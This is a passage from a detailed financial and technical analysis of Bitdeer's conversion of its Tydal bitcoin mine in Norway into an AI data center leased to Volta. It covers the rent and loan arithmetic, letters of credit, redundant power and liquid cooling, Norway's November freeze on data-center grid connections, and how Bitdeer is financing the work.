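| Repayment of the chip loan | −$3.7 billion |
| Interest on the chip loan | −$1.4 billion |
| Interest on the $1.3 billion loan | −$0.9 billion |
| Electricity | −$0.3 billion |
| Left for everything else | $2.2 billion |

"Everything else" includes staff, repairs, bank fees, tax and any equipment the chip loan does not cover. Volta pays interest on the $1.3 billion to reassure Bitdeer, though it may recover some of that interest if the cash earns interest while the banks hold it.

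These costs total about $7.8 billion. If Tydal's share of the Anthropic contract were smaller than that, Volta would lose money on the site over the six years. Lenders are unlikely to have lent $5 billion on those terms, so most or all of the $10 billion probably relates to Tydal. The number of chips is also consistent with this, since dividing 121 megawatts among 36,000 GPUs gives each about 3.4 kilowatts, including its share of the surrounding computers and network equipment.

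Volta's margin is smallest in the early years because its debt is largest then. On the same assumptions, its first-year costs would be about $1.45 billion against income of $1.67 billion. Losing less than two months of income would use up the difference. The real repayment schedule may require smaller payments at the start, but a problem with the chips or a delay in opening the halls could still leave Volta short of cash within months.

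### Six years of income, ten years of rent

The customer contract and the lease end at different times. Assuming that both start when the halls open, they line up like this:

| Lease years | Approximate dates | Rent | Known source of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 2027–2032 | $1.50 billion | Anthropic contract |
| 7–10 | 2033–2036 | $1.16 billion | None announced |
| 11–16 | 2037–2042 | $2.02 billion | None announced, and Volta may leave |

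Less than a third of the $4.7 billion headline figure falls within the period of the reported Anthropic contract. Volta owes $1.16 billion for years seven to ten, but it has no known customer for those years and can't leave the lease without paying. Stanciuc called this gap "the question any lender will ask first".

The gap matters less to Volta's lenders than to Bitdeer, because the loans run for six years from October 2026 and are due at about the time the Anthropic contract ends. CoreWeave's lenders accepted a larger mismatch. Their $2.6 billion loan runs for about five years, while the customer contracts average about three, according to *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). At Tydal, Volta and Bitdeer bear most of the risk from the years without a customer.

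There is a reasonable case for contracts of different lengths. A building and its grid connection remain useful for decades, but AI chips age quickly, and Anthropic has little reason to promise in 2026 that it will still want these ones in 2036. If every contract had to match the shortest, Bitdeer would lease its halls for only six years. Volta instead commits to the building for longer than its customer does, hoping to find a new contract or renew the old one on good terms. TheEnergyMag adds that the Anthropic contract could help finance the project.

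Supporters also point to the shortage of computing. According to 李, Rich Privorotsky of Goldman Sachs, citing Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, argues that demand for computing still exceeds supply and that AI labs with large revenues can afford expensive financing. This argument is stronger for the first six years than for the next four, because nobody knows whether the shortage will last until 2033.

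TheEnergyMag points to a different weakness, which is that Anthropic's supply now depends on "a recently formed intermediary". Bitdeer's rent depends on that intermediary, Volta, as well. Leasing directly to Anthropic would expose a landlord to one company's ability to pay, but Bitdeer also bears the risk that Volta can't install and run 36,000 GPUs while paying 11% interest. 李 asks whether the project's future cash flow can support such costly debt. On the figures above it can, but only if Volta keeps the chips running and Anthropic keeps paying.

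### How a letter of credit works

Bitdeer wants protection against these risks from banks. The type of letter used for this purpose is a standby letter of credit, which pays out only if something goes wrong. It usually works as follows:

1. The tenant asks a bank to issue a letter in favor of the landlord.
2. The bank asks the tenant for security. In Volta's case this appears to be cash borrowed from the loan investors.
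3. The bank issues the letter, which sets the maximum payment, the expiry date and the documents that the landlord must present.
4. If the tenant misses a payment, the landlord sends the documents to the bank. Often it needs only a signed statement that the tenant is in default and owes a certain sum.
5. The bank checks the documents and pays, normally within days.
6. The bank recovers the money from the tenant, or keeps the cash it took as security.

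The bank must pay Bitdeer when it receives correct documents, even if Bitdeer and Volta are in a dispute about the lease. If Volta withheld rent because it thought the cooling was inadequate, it would have to argue about that after the bank had paid. The bank's obligation also usually survives the tenant's bankruptcy, because the bank is paying its own debt to the landlord.

Letters of credit have become common in the data center business. Atkins (2026) reports in *Demand for letters of credit surges as data centres scramble for power* that demand is soaring in the United States, where electricity suppliers require the letters before they commit large amounts of power to developers. Bitdeer is asking Volta for similar protection.

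When two banks provide the security, what Bitdeer can recover if one cannot pay depends on whether the letter of credit makes them severally or jointly liable. Banks that are severally liable each promise only their own share. If two banks each took half of $1.3 billion, Bitdeer could claim up to $650 million from either one, and neither would have to cover the other's share. If they were jointly liable, Bitdeer could demand the full sum from either. The difference is small for banks as strong as JPMorgan, but several liability means Bitdeer should look at the credit of both.

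The cash collateral leaves the banks with little risk. If Bitdeer claims $1.3 billion, the banks pay it and keep the $1.3 billion they are holding. Volta still owes that sum to the investors who lent it, and they lose money if Volta can't repay. Those investors are in effect insuring Bitdeer's rent, which helps explain why they wanted such a high return.

### What is known about the Tydal letters

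The letters were not yet in place in August, when Bitdeer (2026) expected affiliates of JPMorgan and "another top-tier global financial institution" to arrange them, "subject to customary conditions".

Two later events make it more likely that the letters are in place or on schedule. In October, Volta sold the loan that backs them, and on 10 November Bitdeer still included the lease in its third-quarter highlights, as 24/7 Wall St. reported. Neither event proves that a bank has issued a letter. Bitdeer might also choose not to use its right to terminate over a missed milestone, because terminating would leave it with nearly finished halls and no tenant.

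The proposed $1.3 billion is about 49% of the rent for the ten years Volta must stay, and 28% of the rent for all 16 years. It would cover the rent for a little over the first five years of the lease.

The letter's value depends on terms that Bitdeer left out of the announcement, including what Bitdeer may claim and whether the maximum falls over time. A letter that covers only overdue rent would pay out month by month, while one that also covers damages for ending the lease early could pay a large sum at once. Tenants often negotiate reductions in the maximum as they build up a record of paying and as less rent remains to be paid.

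The six-year loan behind the letters comes due in about October 2032. Its investors will then want their $1.3 billion back, but the banks will not release the cash while they might still have to pay Bitdeer. Volta would need new collateral or Bitdeer's agreement to smaller letters. Many leases let the landlord draw the full sum if the tenant has not replaced a letter that is about to expire. Such a clause would protect Bitdeer well in 2032, but there is no mention of one in the August announcement.

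### If Volta fails in year three

If Volta paid for two years and then stopped, around the end of 2028, Bitdeer would have received about $470 million. Another $2.19 billion would be due before Volta had the right to leave at year ten.

How much of that amount Bitdeer would lose depends on the next tenant. The table assumes that the letters are still worth the full $1.3 billion and cover lost future rent, which may not be true.

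| What happens to the halls | Rent lost in years 3–10 | Loss after $1.3 billion from the letters |
|---|---|---|
| Empty for one year, then let for 30% less | $0.83 billion | None |
| Empty for two years, then let for half the rent | $1.35 billion | $0.05 billion |
| Empty until year ten | $2.19 billion | $0.89 billion |

The full-size letters would therefore protect Bitdeer against a long vacancy followed by a steep fall in rents. If they covered only overdue rent, Bitdeer might have to keep the lease in force and claim each month, which would be awkward if it wanted another tenant.

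Much would depend on why Volta failed. If it had simply managed its money badly, Anthropic might still want the computing. Assuming Volta had repaid the chip lenders in equal installments, it would still owe them about $2.5 billion, and GPUs earn nothing without power. The lenders would have a strong reason to pay about $250 million of rent for the third year, keep the machines running and look for a new operator.

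The lenders also have more money in the halls than Bitdeer does. Buildings and electrical systems typically account for 30% to 50% of a data center's capital cost, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom*. At Tydal, the chip loan is more than seven times the roughly $500 million Bitdeer still had to spend as of August, partly because much of the site already existed.

A collapse in demand for AI computing would be worse. Anthropic might stop paying, the chips would lose value, and the lenders would have less reason to rescue the project. Bitdeer would be competing with other landlords for a new tenant, and its own AI cloud business would probably suffer too. The letters would be most useful then, because the banks' promise does not depend on GPU revenue.

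### If Anthropic leaves after year six

If Volta pays on time for six years and Anthropic does not renew, Volta would have paid $1.5 billion in rent by early 2033 and would owe another $1.16 billion over the next four years.

With the chip loan repaid, Volta's costs would be much lower, so it could charge far less than Anthropic pays and still pay Bitdeer. Rent and electricity in year seven would come to about $330 million, or $1.04 an hour for each GPU if all 36,000 ran constantly. Anthropic's $10 billion works out at about $5.30 an hour for each GPU. Staff and repairs would add to the $1.04, and if half the chips were idle, the rest would each have to earn about $2.08 an hour to cover rent and electricity.

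The chips would be six years old, and newer ones will probably do far more computing with the same electricity, so customers may pay very little for the old ones. Volta could replace them, but that might require another loan of several billion dollars. Lenders charged 11% on the earlier loan even with Anthropic's contract behind it, so they would probably want Volta to sign a new customer before lending again.

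Volta might instead let its Norwegian subsidiary default, though its first $1.3 billion loan gives it some reason not to. If Bitdeer claimed on the letters, the banks would keep the cash and Volta would still have to repay the investors. The Business Times names the parent group, Volta Infrastructure Holdings, as the borrower. If that is correct, the parent would still owe the debt after abandoning the subsidiary.

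At their full value, the letters would cover all of the remaining $1.16 billion, even if the halls stayed empty until year ten. But if they had shrunk in proportion to the rent left in the ten-year period, they would be worth about $570 million, or two years of rent. The six-year loan behind them would have come due a few months earlier, just as Volta was losing its only known customer at the site. Bitdeer's protection after 2032 may therefore depend on whether Volta can refinance then, or whether Bitdeer has the right to draw the money before the letters expire.

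## Converting the Tydal bitcoin mine into an AI data center

The Tydal mine already had a 180-megawatt power supply, usually the hardest part of an AI data center to obtain. Bitdeer has removed the mining machines and is fitting out four halls for Volta with backup power, liquid cooling and fiber connections. The first phase is due on 31 December 2026. A national freeze on new data center connections put the opening date in doubt, but hundreds of workers were still on the site in late November, less than two weeks after the freeze.

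### What the mine had and what it lacked

A bitcoin mine needs a lot of electricity and cooling but little else. An AI data center needs both of these in a more demanding form, and several things that a miner can do without:

| | Bitcoin mine | AI data center |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a power cut | No income while the machines are off | Interrupted service and lost work |
| Backup power | Little or none | Batteries, spare equipment and a second supply |
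| Heat | Spread over many small machines | Concentrated in racks that can draw over 200 kilowatts |
| Data connection | An ordinary internet line | High-capacity fiber and a fast network between GPUs |

Each hash is independent of the one before, so a miner can switch off at short notice and lose only the income for the time it is off. Grid operators value this because they can ask a mine to stop when power is scarce. In AI training, thousands of GPUs work on one task and constantly exchange results. A fault in one part can halt the whole job, which then has to restart from the last saved copy. If the laboratory uses Tydal to answer its customers' requests, an outage will affect those customers immediately. An uptime of 99.9% allows almost nine hours of outages a year, while 99.99% allows about 53 minutes.

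Tydal was easier to convert than many mines because its newest halls used water-cooled machines and already had pumps and pipes. Bitdeer may not be able to reuse all of this equipment. AI chips need cleaner coolant than most industrial systems because the coolant flows through very narrow channels, and the pumps need backup.

Miners send and receive little data, so Bitdeer also had to improve the site's network connections. Bryhni told Digi.no in August that the company had leased dark fiber in many directions. Dark fiber is cable that customers light with their own equipment, so they can add capacity without waiting for a telephone company. Tydal's remoteness should not slow the service much, because a signal in fiber covers 1,000 kilometers in about five milliseconds.

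Mining at Tydal has stopped completely. Bryhni told the regional newspaper Adresseavisen during the summer that the machines were gone, according to Digi.no. Bitdeer therefore gave up the site's mining income at least five months before it could collect any rent from Volta.

### Hydropower, batteries and spare equipment

Tydal has only 770 residents, but it lies among hydropower stations and on a main power line between Norway and Sweden. Bryhni jokes in *Hvis du er et elektron, er Tydal veldig sentralt* (Viseth, 2026) that Tydal is very central if you are an electron. Bitdeer's plans describe a direct connection to hydropower through regional substations, and the site has two grid connections.

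Being close to the power stations reduces transmission losses and the number of lines that can fail, but Tydal still depends on the shared grid. In a dry year, low reservoirs would raise the price of its electricity along with everyone else's. Norway has five electricity price areas, and Tydal is in the central one, where power has usually been cheaper than in the south. Cables to Germany and Britain tie southern prices more closely to prices in those countries.

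Bitcoin mining machines draw almost constant power, but GPUs working on one task tend to calculate at the same time and then pause at the same time to exchange data, so a large site's demand can jump or drop by many megawatts within seconds. Cedar News' *Hastverk i kulissene da Statnett innførte full stans for nye datasentre* (2026) reports that such swings can cause power cuts.

According to Viseth, Bitdeer is dealing with this by installing a high-voltage capacitor bank, which smooths the GPUs' uneven demand, and a battery that can supply the site's full 180 megawatts. Viseth calls the battery the largest in the Nordic countries. The 180 megawatts is how fast it can deliver electricity, and how long it lasts depends on how much energy it stores. It would need 15 megawatt-hours to run the whole site for five minutes, and 180 for an hour. Once the battery ran out, the site would depend on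 its second grid connection or on generators.

Bryhni calls Tydal a "breathing data center" because it can switch to batteries when the grid is under strain. This would restore some of the flexibility that the grid lost when the miners left. Batteries are more limited than a mine, which can stay off for days, because they soon need recharging. They also back up Volta's computers, so if Bitdeer draws on them to help the grid and a fault follows, less energy remains for the computers.

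The electrical equipment inside the site will have 4N/3 redundancy, meaning a third more capacity than the full load requires. For a hall that needs 30 megawatts, about the size of each Volta hall if all four are equal, Bitdeer would install four 10-megawatt power systems. Normally each would carry 7.5 megawatts. If one failed, the other three would carry 10 megawatts each and the hall would keep running.

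The table compares this with having no spare equipment and with 2N, in which a data center duplicates everything. It assumes that failures are unrelated and that each system is out of service 1% of the time, a figure used only for illustration.

| Design | Systems installed | Total capacity | Hours a year below 30 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | Three of 10 MW | 30 MW | 260 |
| 4N/3 | Four of 10 MW | 40 MW | 5 |
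| 2N | Two of 30 MW | 60 MW | 1 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first spare system. For 121 IT megawatts, 4N/3 requires about 161 megawatts of equipment and 2N requires 242, so Bitdeer uses a third less equipment but accepts a slightly higher risk. The risk increases when workers take one system out for maintenance, because the hall then has no spare. If a fire or a software error disables two systems at once, the hall will not have enough power.

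### Rubin racks and liquid cooling

Nvidia's standard rack for its Vera Rubin computers, the NVL72, is a cabinet containing 72 GPUs. If Volta uses these racks, its roughly 36,000 GPUs will fill about 500 of them. Dividing 121 megawatts by 500 gives about 242 kilowatts per rack, including a share of the power for storage and network equipment. A conventional server rack draws about 10 kilowatts.

Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, and air cannot carry it away fast enough. To remove 242 kilowatts with air that warms by 10°C, fans would have to push about 20 cubic meters through the rack every second. Water that warms by the same amount can do it with about six liters a second. Nvidia therefore designed the Rubin rack for liquid cooling, which works in a closed loop:

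1. Pumps send coolant through metal plates attached to the chips.
2. The coolant absorbs heat and flows to a heat exchanger.
3. There the heat passes through a metal wall into a second water circuit, without the liquids mixing.
4. The second circuit carries the heat out of the building, and the cooled liquid returns to the chips.

A closed loop reuses the same liquid, so it loses little water. Some data centers instead cool by evaporation and have to keep replacing the water they lose. Tydal's cold climate and lake water make it easier to cool the liquid. Nvidia's racks also accept coolant as warm as 45°C, so the site should rarely need the electric chillers that account for much of the power used for cooling elsewhere.

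This is why the expected PUE is 1.1, which leaves only 12 megawatts for pumps, fans, lighting and electrical losses. Industry surveys put the average at around 1.55. At that level, 121 IT megawatts would need 188 gross megawatts, more than the whole Tydal campus has. Efficient cooling therefore lets Bitdeer rent out more capacity.

The 1.1 figure compares two capacities, but data center operators normally calculate PUE from the energy used over a year, so the yearly result will depend on how busy the computers are. If half of the 12 megawatts runs all the time and the rest rises with computing, then at half power the computers would draw 60.5 megawatts and the rest of the site about 9, giving a PUE of 1.15. A higher PUE in the first months could simply mean that Volta was still installing its machines.

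### The building contract and the schedule

Bitdeer's contractor, Data Center Installations AS (DCI), has belonged to Sparc Group, a Swedish group of installation companies, since 2025. Under the agreement that Bitdeer (2026) announced in March, DCI is to develop and convert the whole site, with 180 gross megawatts of installed capacity.

DCI's share of the project is worth about 1 billion kroner (roughly $105 million), according to a summary of Sparc's announcement, *Sparc Group, through Data Center Installations AS, enters into agreement*. This is far less than the about $500 million Bitdeer still had to spend in August. Much of the remaining budget probably goes to equipment Bitdeer buys directly, since it had ordered most of the items with long delivery times by May.

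In March, Bitdeer expected DCI to complete the full 180 megawatts "as early as December 2026". By August it planned to open only 37% of that capacity by the end of December:

| Part of the site | IT MW | Gross MW | Target date | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase one | 60.5 | 66.5 | 31 December 2026 | Volta |
| Phase two | 60.5 | 66.5 | 31 March 2027 | Volta |
| Two further halls | About 43 | 47 | Second half of 2027 | Bitdeer's AI cloud |

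The later dates may partly reflect Volta's needs, since a tenant cannot install 500 racks at once. Bitdeer may have delayed the two further halls to prioritize its paying tenant. The campus will be complete at least six months later than Bitdeer hoped in March.

Digi.no reports that Bitdeer's AI cloud business will use the two halls outside the lease and sell computing power to its own customers. The table's estimate of 43 IT megawatts for these halls assumes the same PUE as in Volta's halls. That much power would support almost 13,000 Rubin GPUs, which Bitdeer would have to buy or lease itself.

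Bryhni has already promised Norwegian researchers computing time at Tydal. One million GPU-hours will go as a gift to SimulaMet, the research center where Bryhni works, and NTNU, the technical university in Trondheim. Another million will later go to recipients not yet chosen. One million hours equals about 114 GPUs running for a year, less than 1% of what the two halls could hold. It is still a substantial amount for the researchers, whose current machine, Olivia, has 448 GPUs and would need three months to supply as many hours. Rubin GPUs are also faster than Olivia's. Fossen values the gift at 100 million kroner, or about $10.50 per GPU-hour. That is twice the $5.30 implied by the reported Anthropic contract, so Fossen's estimate may be too high.

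The best recent evidence of progress comes from Bryhni, who compares the site to an anthill in Viseth's article of 20 November and says operations will begin at New Year. Viseth describes the schedule as very tight. Having hundreds of workers on site six weeks before the deadline shows that Bitdeer is trying hard to meet it, but not how much work remains. The hardest stage often comes at the end, when engineers test the power and cooling systems together and cause failures to see whether the spare equipment takes over.

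Volta also needs GPUs to install in the completed halls. It borrowed the money for the GPUs on 15 October, eleven weeks before the target date for phase one, and neither company has announced that Rubin racks have reached Tydal. Bitdeer could therefore deliver the first phase on time while the laboratory waits weeks or months for its computers.

Some claims in the Norwegian coverage are greatly exaggerated or hard to support. Bryhni told Viseth that Volta's investment would be about ten times the value of the lease, or 500 billion kroner. That would be more than $50 billion, while Volta's loan for the GPUs is $3.7 billion. Viseth also calls Tydal Europe's largest AI data center, but the company Nscale is building a site in Narvik, in northern Norway, with 230 megawatts of reserved power. Bitdeer more cautiously expects Tydal to be Norway's largest *operating* AI data center when complete,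 and one of the largest in Europe.

### The November freeze on grid connections

On 9 November, Statnett, the state company that runs Norway's high-voltage grid, paused new reservations of grid capacity for data centers until 1 August 2027 at the latest. It also stopped processing new applications for technical approval during the pause, according to Enerdata's *Statnett pauses new grid capacity for data centres in Norway* (2026). This may explain why Tydal was in danger even though it had been connected for years. Permission to run mining machines, which draw steady power, does not automatically cover GPUs, whose demand fluctuates sharply.

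Statnett had received far more requests for grid capacity than it could meet. Evertiq's *Norge stoppar ytterligare datacenter från att ansluta till elnätet* (2026) reports requests for 18,000 megawatts on top of the capacity that data centers had already reserved or were queuing for. That is a hundred times Tydal's supply and more than two-thirds of Norway's highest recorded electricity demand. Many of these projects will never be built, because developers often apply in several places and build in only one.

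The freeze also affected data centers that already had reservations. *Forvirret av datasenter-frysen?* (Sævold, 2026) explains that the effect on them depended on how far construction had advanced. In the same article, Bryhni calls the eight-month pause "an eternity" in the AI industry. Four days later, *Disse nært forestående datasentrene rammes av Statnett-frysen* (Sævold, 2026) reported that only six of the 24 reservations due before August could go ahead as normal.

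Tydal was among the sites that escaped the freeze. Viseth writes that the freeze could have led to a breach of contract and large costs, but that within hours it became clear the site could start as planned. Waiting until August would have delayed phase one by seven months and phase two by four. At the first-year rate, Bitdeer would have gone without about $107 million in rent, and Volta might have gained a reason to leave the lease.

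The freeze makes existing connections more valuable for sites that escaped it. Power was already scarce enough to end some projects. Sævold (2026) reports in *Dropper flere datasenterplaner i Norge* that the Icelandic company atNorth gave up its reserved power for two Norwegian projects because the wait had become too long. New competitors cannot reserve capacity until August, so Bitdeer should find it easier to attract customers for its two further halls. It may also have a stronger position if Volta considers leaving in 2036, although Norway could build a lot of new grid capacity by then.

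### New rules for data centers

The government changed its position on data centers within four months. Digi.no's *Flere partier krever konsesjonskrav for datasentre* (2026) reported that in July the digitalization minister, Karianne Tung, rejected calls to require licenses for data centers. Tung argued that power shortages should be dealt with through energy policy and that licensing might break European trade rules. Norway already required data centers to register.

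By November, Torgeir Micaelsen had become minister and the government wanted a licensing system after all. On the day of the freeze, the digitalization ministry announced in *Regjeringen vil ha en kontrollert vekst av samfunnsnyttige datasentre i Norge* (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, 2026) that it wanted controlled growth and data centers that were as useful to society as possible. It had not decided what "useful" meant, but *Regjeringen vil satse på «samfunnsnyttige» datasentre* (Tveitdal, 2026) reports that ministers were considering Denmark's approach, which defines the term in law.

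On 3 December, five parties with a majority in parliament agreed on stricter rules for data centers. *Flertall for strengere datasenterregler. Rødt vil ha stans* (Teige, 2026) reports that they want the government to draw up a national plan and study a permit system. Grid companies would regularly remove unrealistic projects from the queue, and developers might pay a fee for large reservations they do not use. The parties also want data centers to contribute to new power production, according to *Flertall for strengere regulering av datasentre* (Tveitdal, 2026). Parliament has provisionally scheduled the matter for 11 December, so these are still proposals.

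The agreement is fairly good news for Tydal. The Centre Party and the Christian Democrats had demanded a halt to new data centers, but *Fra hasteforslag om datasenterstans til forlik* (Sævold, 2026) reports that they accepted a deal without one. Sites that already have technical approval may connect while the government writes the rules. Bryhni also expects Tydal to meet many of the future licensing requirements because it has followed Statnett's newest technical standards.

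The two further halls face more uncertainty, since Bitdeer plans to open them after the pause ends, when new rules may be in force. The whole site also faces a smaller risk. *Åpner for inngrep i eksisterende datasentre* (Nejad, 2026) reports that Lars Haltbrekken, a member of parliament for the Socialist Left Party, is open to intervening in existing data centers. His party is not part of the December agreement, so such a measure looks unlikely for now, but Volta's lease runs for at least ten years, and Norway will hold several elections in that time.

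Tydal would probably have faced more political pressure if it had remained a mine. In June 2025 the government announced plans to temporarily ban new data centers that mine cryptocurrency, because it said they use a lot of power and create few jobs. The plan covered only new sites, so it did not force Bitdeer to stop mining at Tydal, but it suggested that the government would be unlikely to favor mines when grid capacity ran short.

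### Local jobs and the use of hydropower

The municipality of Tydal sees only advantages in the project. Evertiq, citing the Swedish broadcaster SVT, reports that the municipality expects more than 100 permanent jobs, plus work for local service companies. Jens Arne Kvello, a local politician, said that a rural municipality normally has to offer financial support to attract a business, but that the opposite was true here. Kvello belongs to the Centre Party, which was demanding a halt to new data centers at the national level.

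A hundred jobs would be a lot for a municipality of 770 people, even if some workers commute. But about 50 of them already existed in August, and Bryhni told Digi.no that the total includes specialists employed by the customers. The company is also building 15 houses in the municipality and had finished nine by August. Norwegian municipalities may tax commercial property at up to 0.7% a year, so each billion kroner of taxable value could bring in as much as 7 million kroner a year, or about 9,000 per resident.

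The benefits look smaller next to the electricity the site would use. Bryhni estimates that 180 megawatts is about half of what the city of Trondheim uses. Running all year, the site would consume almost 1.6 terawatt-hours, around 1% of Norway's annual production. It would support roughly one job for every two megawatts. Resvoll (2026) reports in *Rapport* that researchers at the institute Sintef and NTNU found that data centers create less local value than other power-intensive industry. NTNU professor Asgeir Tomasgard told Resvoll that Norway has not previously had to choose between uses of power.

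Tydal and the researchers can both be right, because a small municipality gains from any large employer, while the country might gain more if a factory used the same electricity. Tydal has no such factory waiting to move in, but Norway's power is in demand elsewhere. Several organizations, companies and parties called for a halt to data center construction before the November freeze, according to Klar Tale's *Varsler strenge regler for datasentre* (2026).

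Converting the Tydal mine adds little to electricity demand compared with late 2025, because the mine had nearly the same capacity as the new data center. The usual objection that a new data center takes power from other users therefore applies less directly here. But the conversion makes the existing demand harder to remove. The mine might have closed if bitcoin's price fell or electricity became expensive, which would have freed its power for other users. Volta has committed to the site until about 2036, and its customers will expect the computers to keep running when power is short.

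Critics can also point out that most of the profit will go abroad. Bryhni and Lars Naas sold the company to Bitdeer in 2024, and Bryhni blames Norway's wealth tax for the sale. The site had become so valuable that the yearly tax was many times Bryhni's salary as a professor. Bryhni told Viseth that Norway would have been wiser to keep half of the data center Norwegian-owned. Norway will still tax the local subsidiary's profits, but Bitdeer's shareholders will receive what remains after tax and debt payments.

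### Plans for the waste heat

The computers will release about as much heat as they use in electricity, up to 121 megawatts from Volta's halls alone. Norway does not require Tydal to use this heat, but the company has built a road to a nearby municipal plot and laid district heating pipes, fiber and power conduits there.

In March, Bitdeer said it planned to use the heat to grow food on neighboring land. In November, Bryhni still described greenhouses for tomatoes, cucumbers and perhaps mangoes as a dream, and no grower has announced a contract to use the heat.

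Growers have a reason to be interested. Many heat their greenhouses by burning propane, which also supplies carbon dioxide that helps plants grow, but Bryhni says Norway will ban the practice from 2031. Data center heat could replace the warmth but not the carbon dioxide, so Bryhni has suggested adding a land-based farm for Arctic char, a relative of salmon. The farm would supply water rich in carbon dioxide, and the fish waste could serve as fertilizer. Another idea is to turn wood chips into biochar, a form of charcoal.

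Even a successful greenhouse would probably use only a small part of the heat, and the least in summer, when the computers would produce as much as in winter. Heat is expensive to move over long distances, and Tydal has few buildings to warm. Bitdeer will therefore need enough cooling to remove all the heat itself.

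## How Bitdeer is financing the work and how its shares have fared

In August 2026, Bitdeer still had to spend about $500 million to finish Volta's halls at Tydal. On 30 September, the whole company held $213.7 million in cash and restricted cash (cash reserved for set purposes), according to *Bitdeer (NASDAQ: BTDR) revenue jumps 89%* (Jones, 2026). Bitdeer plans to borrow against Volta's rent and expects the loan to exceed the remaining cost. It already owed $1.8 billion in June and had raised nearly half a billion dollars in the first half of the year by selling new shares. Raising that much again by selling shares would now dilute existing shareholders far more, because the share price fell from $11.37 on the day before the lease announcement to about $2.69 on 25 November.

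### Remaining cost and total cost

The $500 million is about $4 million per IT megawatt. New AI data centers often cost $10 million or more per IT megawatt, excluding the computers. Tydal costs less partly because it already had a power supply, buildings and a water-cooling system.

The $4 million also leaves out everything Bitdeer paid before August, including the purchase of the local company in 2024, the expansion for mining machines finished in 2025, and any payments for the equipment it had ordered by May. The notes to Bitdeer's announcement define cost per IT megawatt as total construction and fit-out cost divided by capacity, but the figure covers only the remaining cost. Comparing it with another developer's total would therefore make Tydal look cheaper than it is.

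The return is also uncertain because Bitdeer has not disclosed the total cost. At Bitdeer's estimated margin, the first full year of rent would leave about $209 million of net operating income (NOI). The table shows that income divided by the remaining cost and by two larger, illustrative totals.

| Cost included | Amount | First-year NOI as a share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining cost only | $500 million | 42% |
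| Illustrative total | $800 million | 26% |
| Illustrative total at about $10 million per IT MW | $1.2 billion | 17% |

The 42% is still useful for deciding whether to finish the halls. Stopping wouldn't recover the money Bitdeer has already spent, so only the remaining cost matters, and finishing was clearly worthwhile if Volta pays. For shareholders judging how well Bitdeer has invested in Tydal since it arrived, 42% is far too high. It also leaves out interest during construction and the mining income Bitdeer gave up when it removed the machines.

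The $500 million covers only the 121 IT megawatts for Volta. The two further halls would cost about $170 million more at the same $4 million per megawatt, excluding any chips Bitdeer bought for them.

### How a landlord borrows against a lease

A lender financing a single building usually lends to the company that owns it, which at Tydal is Bitdeer's local subsidiary. The lender takes a claim on the building, the lease and any money due under letters of credit. The tenant often pays rent into an account the lender controls. The rent covers running costs first, then interest and repayments, and the parent receives what remains. If the borrower defaults, the lender can take over the site and collect the rent, but it often has no right to pursue the parent for any shortfall. The lender therefore cares more about the tenant than about the parent's other businesses.

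To decide how much to lend, it compares the building's income with the yearly payments on the loan, using the debt service coverage ratio:

coverage ratio = net operating income ÷ (interest + repayments)

At a ratio of 1.5, Tydal's first-year NOI of $209 million could support payments of about $139 million. Bitdeer would keep the other $70 million unless income fell, when it would help cover the lender's payments.

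The size of the loan then depends on the interest rate and on how many years of rent the lender will rely on. The next table is based on a ratio of 1.5, NOI growth of 3% a year, and full repayment by the end of the period. It leaves out tax. Bitdeer has not announced terms, so the two interest rates are only examples, although the higher one is close to the return investors demanded from Volta in October.

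| Rent the lender relies on | Loan at 8% interest | Loan at 12% interest |
|---|---|---|
| Six years, the length of the reported Anthropic contract | $0.69 billion | $0.61 billion |
| Ten years, until Volta may leave | $1.05 billion | $0.88 billion |
| All 16 years | $1.48 billion | $1.14 billion |

Every one of these loans is larger than the $500 million Bitdeer had left to spend. A landlord can borrow more than a building costs to finish because the lender bases the loan on future rent, and much of the spending has already been done. In August, Bitdeer said it expected "significant excess capital" from the Tydal loan, which it would use to speed up other AI projects. Based on the ten-year figures, the excess would be roughly $380 million to $550 million.

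Lending against all 16 years of the lease, rather than just the ten Volta has to pay for, would add about $260 million to $430 million to the loan. Few lenders would count on Volta staying after the ten years unless they could charge a higher interest rate or lend less.

The banks' letters of credit protect against the other risk, that Volta stops paying before year ten. They are planned to total $1.3 billion, more than either ten-year loan in the table, so a lender that could claim the full amount after a default would risk little. The lender would be less protected if the letters had narrower terms or their value shrank over time.

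Lenders also have to consider whether Bitdeer will finish the building, since Volta owes no rent for a hall that isn't ready. They often release a construction loan in stages as the work progresses, or ask the parent company to cover any overspending. Bitdeer would find it easier to borrow once the first phase opens, but it has to pay for most of the work before then.

Banks and investment firms have lent to Norwegian data centers before. In April 2025, DLA Piper (2025) announced a €371 million loan to the data center company Green Mountain, led by a unit of the Australian bank Macquarie and secured by a 90-megawatt site near Hamar. That November, Bulk Infrastructure (2025) closed a €410 million loan to expand its campus outside Kristiansand. ABN Amro, Citibank Europe and Nordea arranged it, according to the law firm White & Case.

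Green Mountain borrowed about €4.1 million (roughly $4.6 million) per megawatt. At that rate, Bitdeer could raise about $560 million against Tydal's 121 IT megawatts, or about $610 million if the 133 gross megawatts are the right comparison. Either amount would cover the remaining cost with only a modest excess. Bitdeer therefore needs its lenders to value the Volta lease more generously than Macquarie valued Green Mountain's site. Tydal's rent is high by 2025 standards, which helps, but Volta is less than a year old.

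Borrowing more than Tydal needs also carries a risk for Bitdeer. If it borrowed $1 billion, spent $500 million on Tydal and put the rest into another site that failed, Tydal's rent would still have to repay the full $1 billion. For up to ten years, Bitdeer would receive only what was left after those payments.

### Whether the Tydal loan has closed

In August, Bitdeer said it had engaged "leading financial institutions" to lead the financing. It did not name them or give an amount, an interest rate or a closing date. Morgan Stanley, Barclays and Northland Securities advised Bitdeer on the lease, but that role does not commit them to lend.

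Bitdeer's cash fell by $283 million between the end of June and the end of September. The Tydal loan, of $500 million or more, would normally have raised it, so Bitdeer had probably not received the money by then. It is unclear whether the loan has closed since. If Bitdeer was still negotiating in October, it faced a difficult market, because investors were then demanding about 12% to lend to Volta, whose rent would repay the loan.

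Work on the site continued while Bitdeer arranged the money, with hundreds of people still working there in late November. Bitdeer must have financed the work with its general funds, the loan or credit from suppliers. Across the whole company, it owed suppliers $177 million at the end of June, up from $120 million six months earlier.

### Debts and cash in the rest of the company

The rest of Bitdeer could not easily have paid for Tydal. At the end of June, Bitdeer owed these amounts:

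| Lender | Due within a year | Due later |
|---|---|---|
| A related party | $0.49 billion | $0.14 billion |
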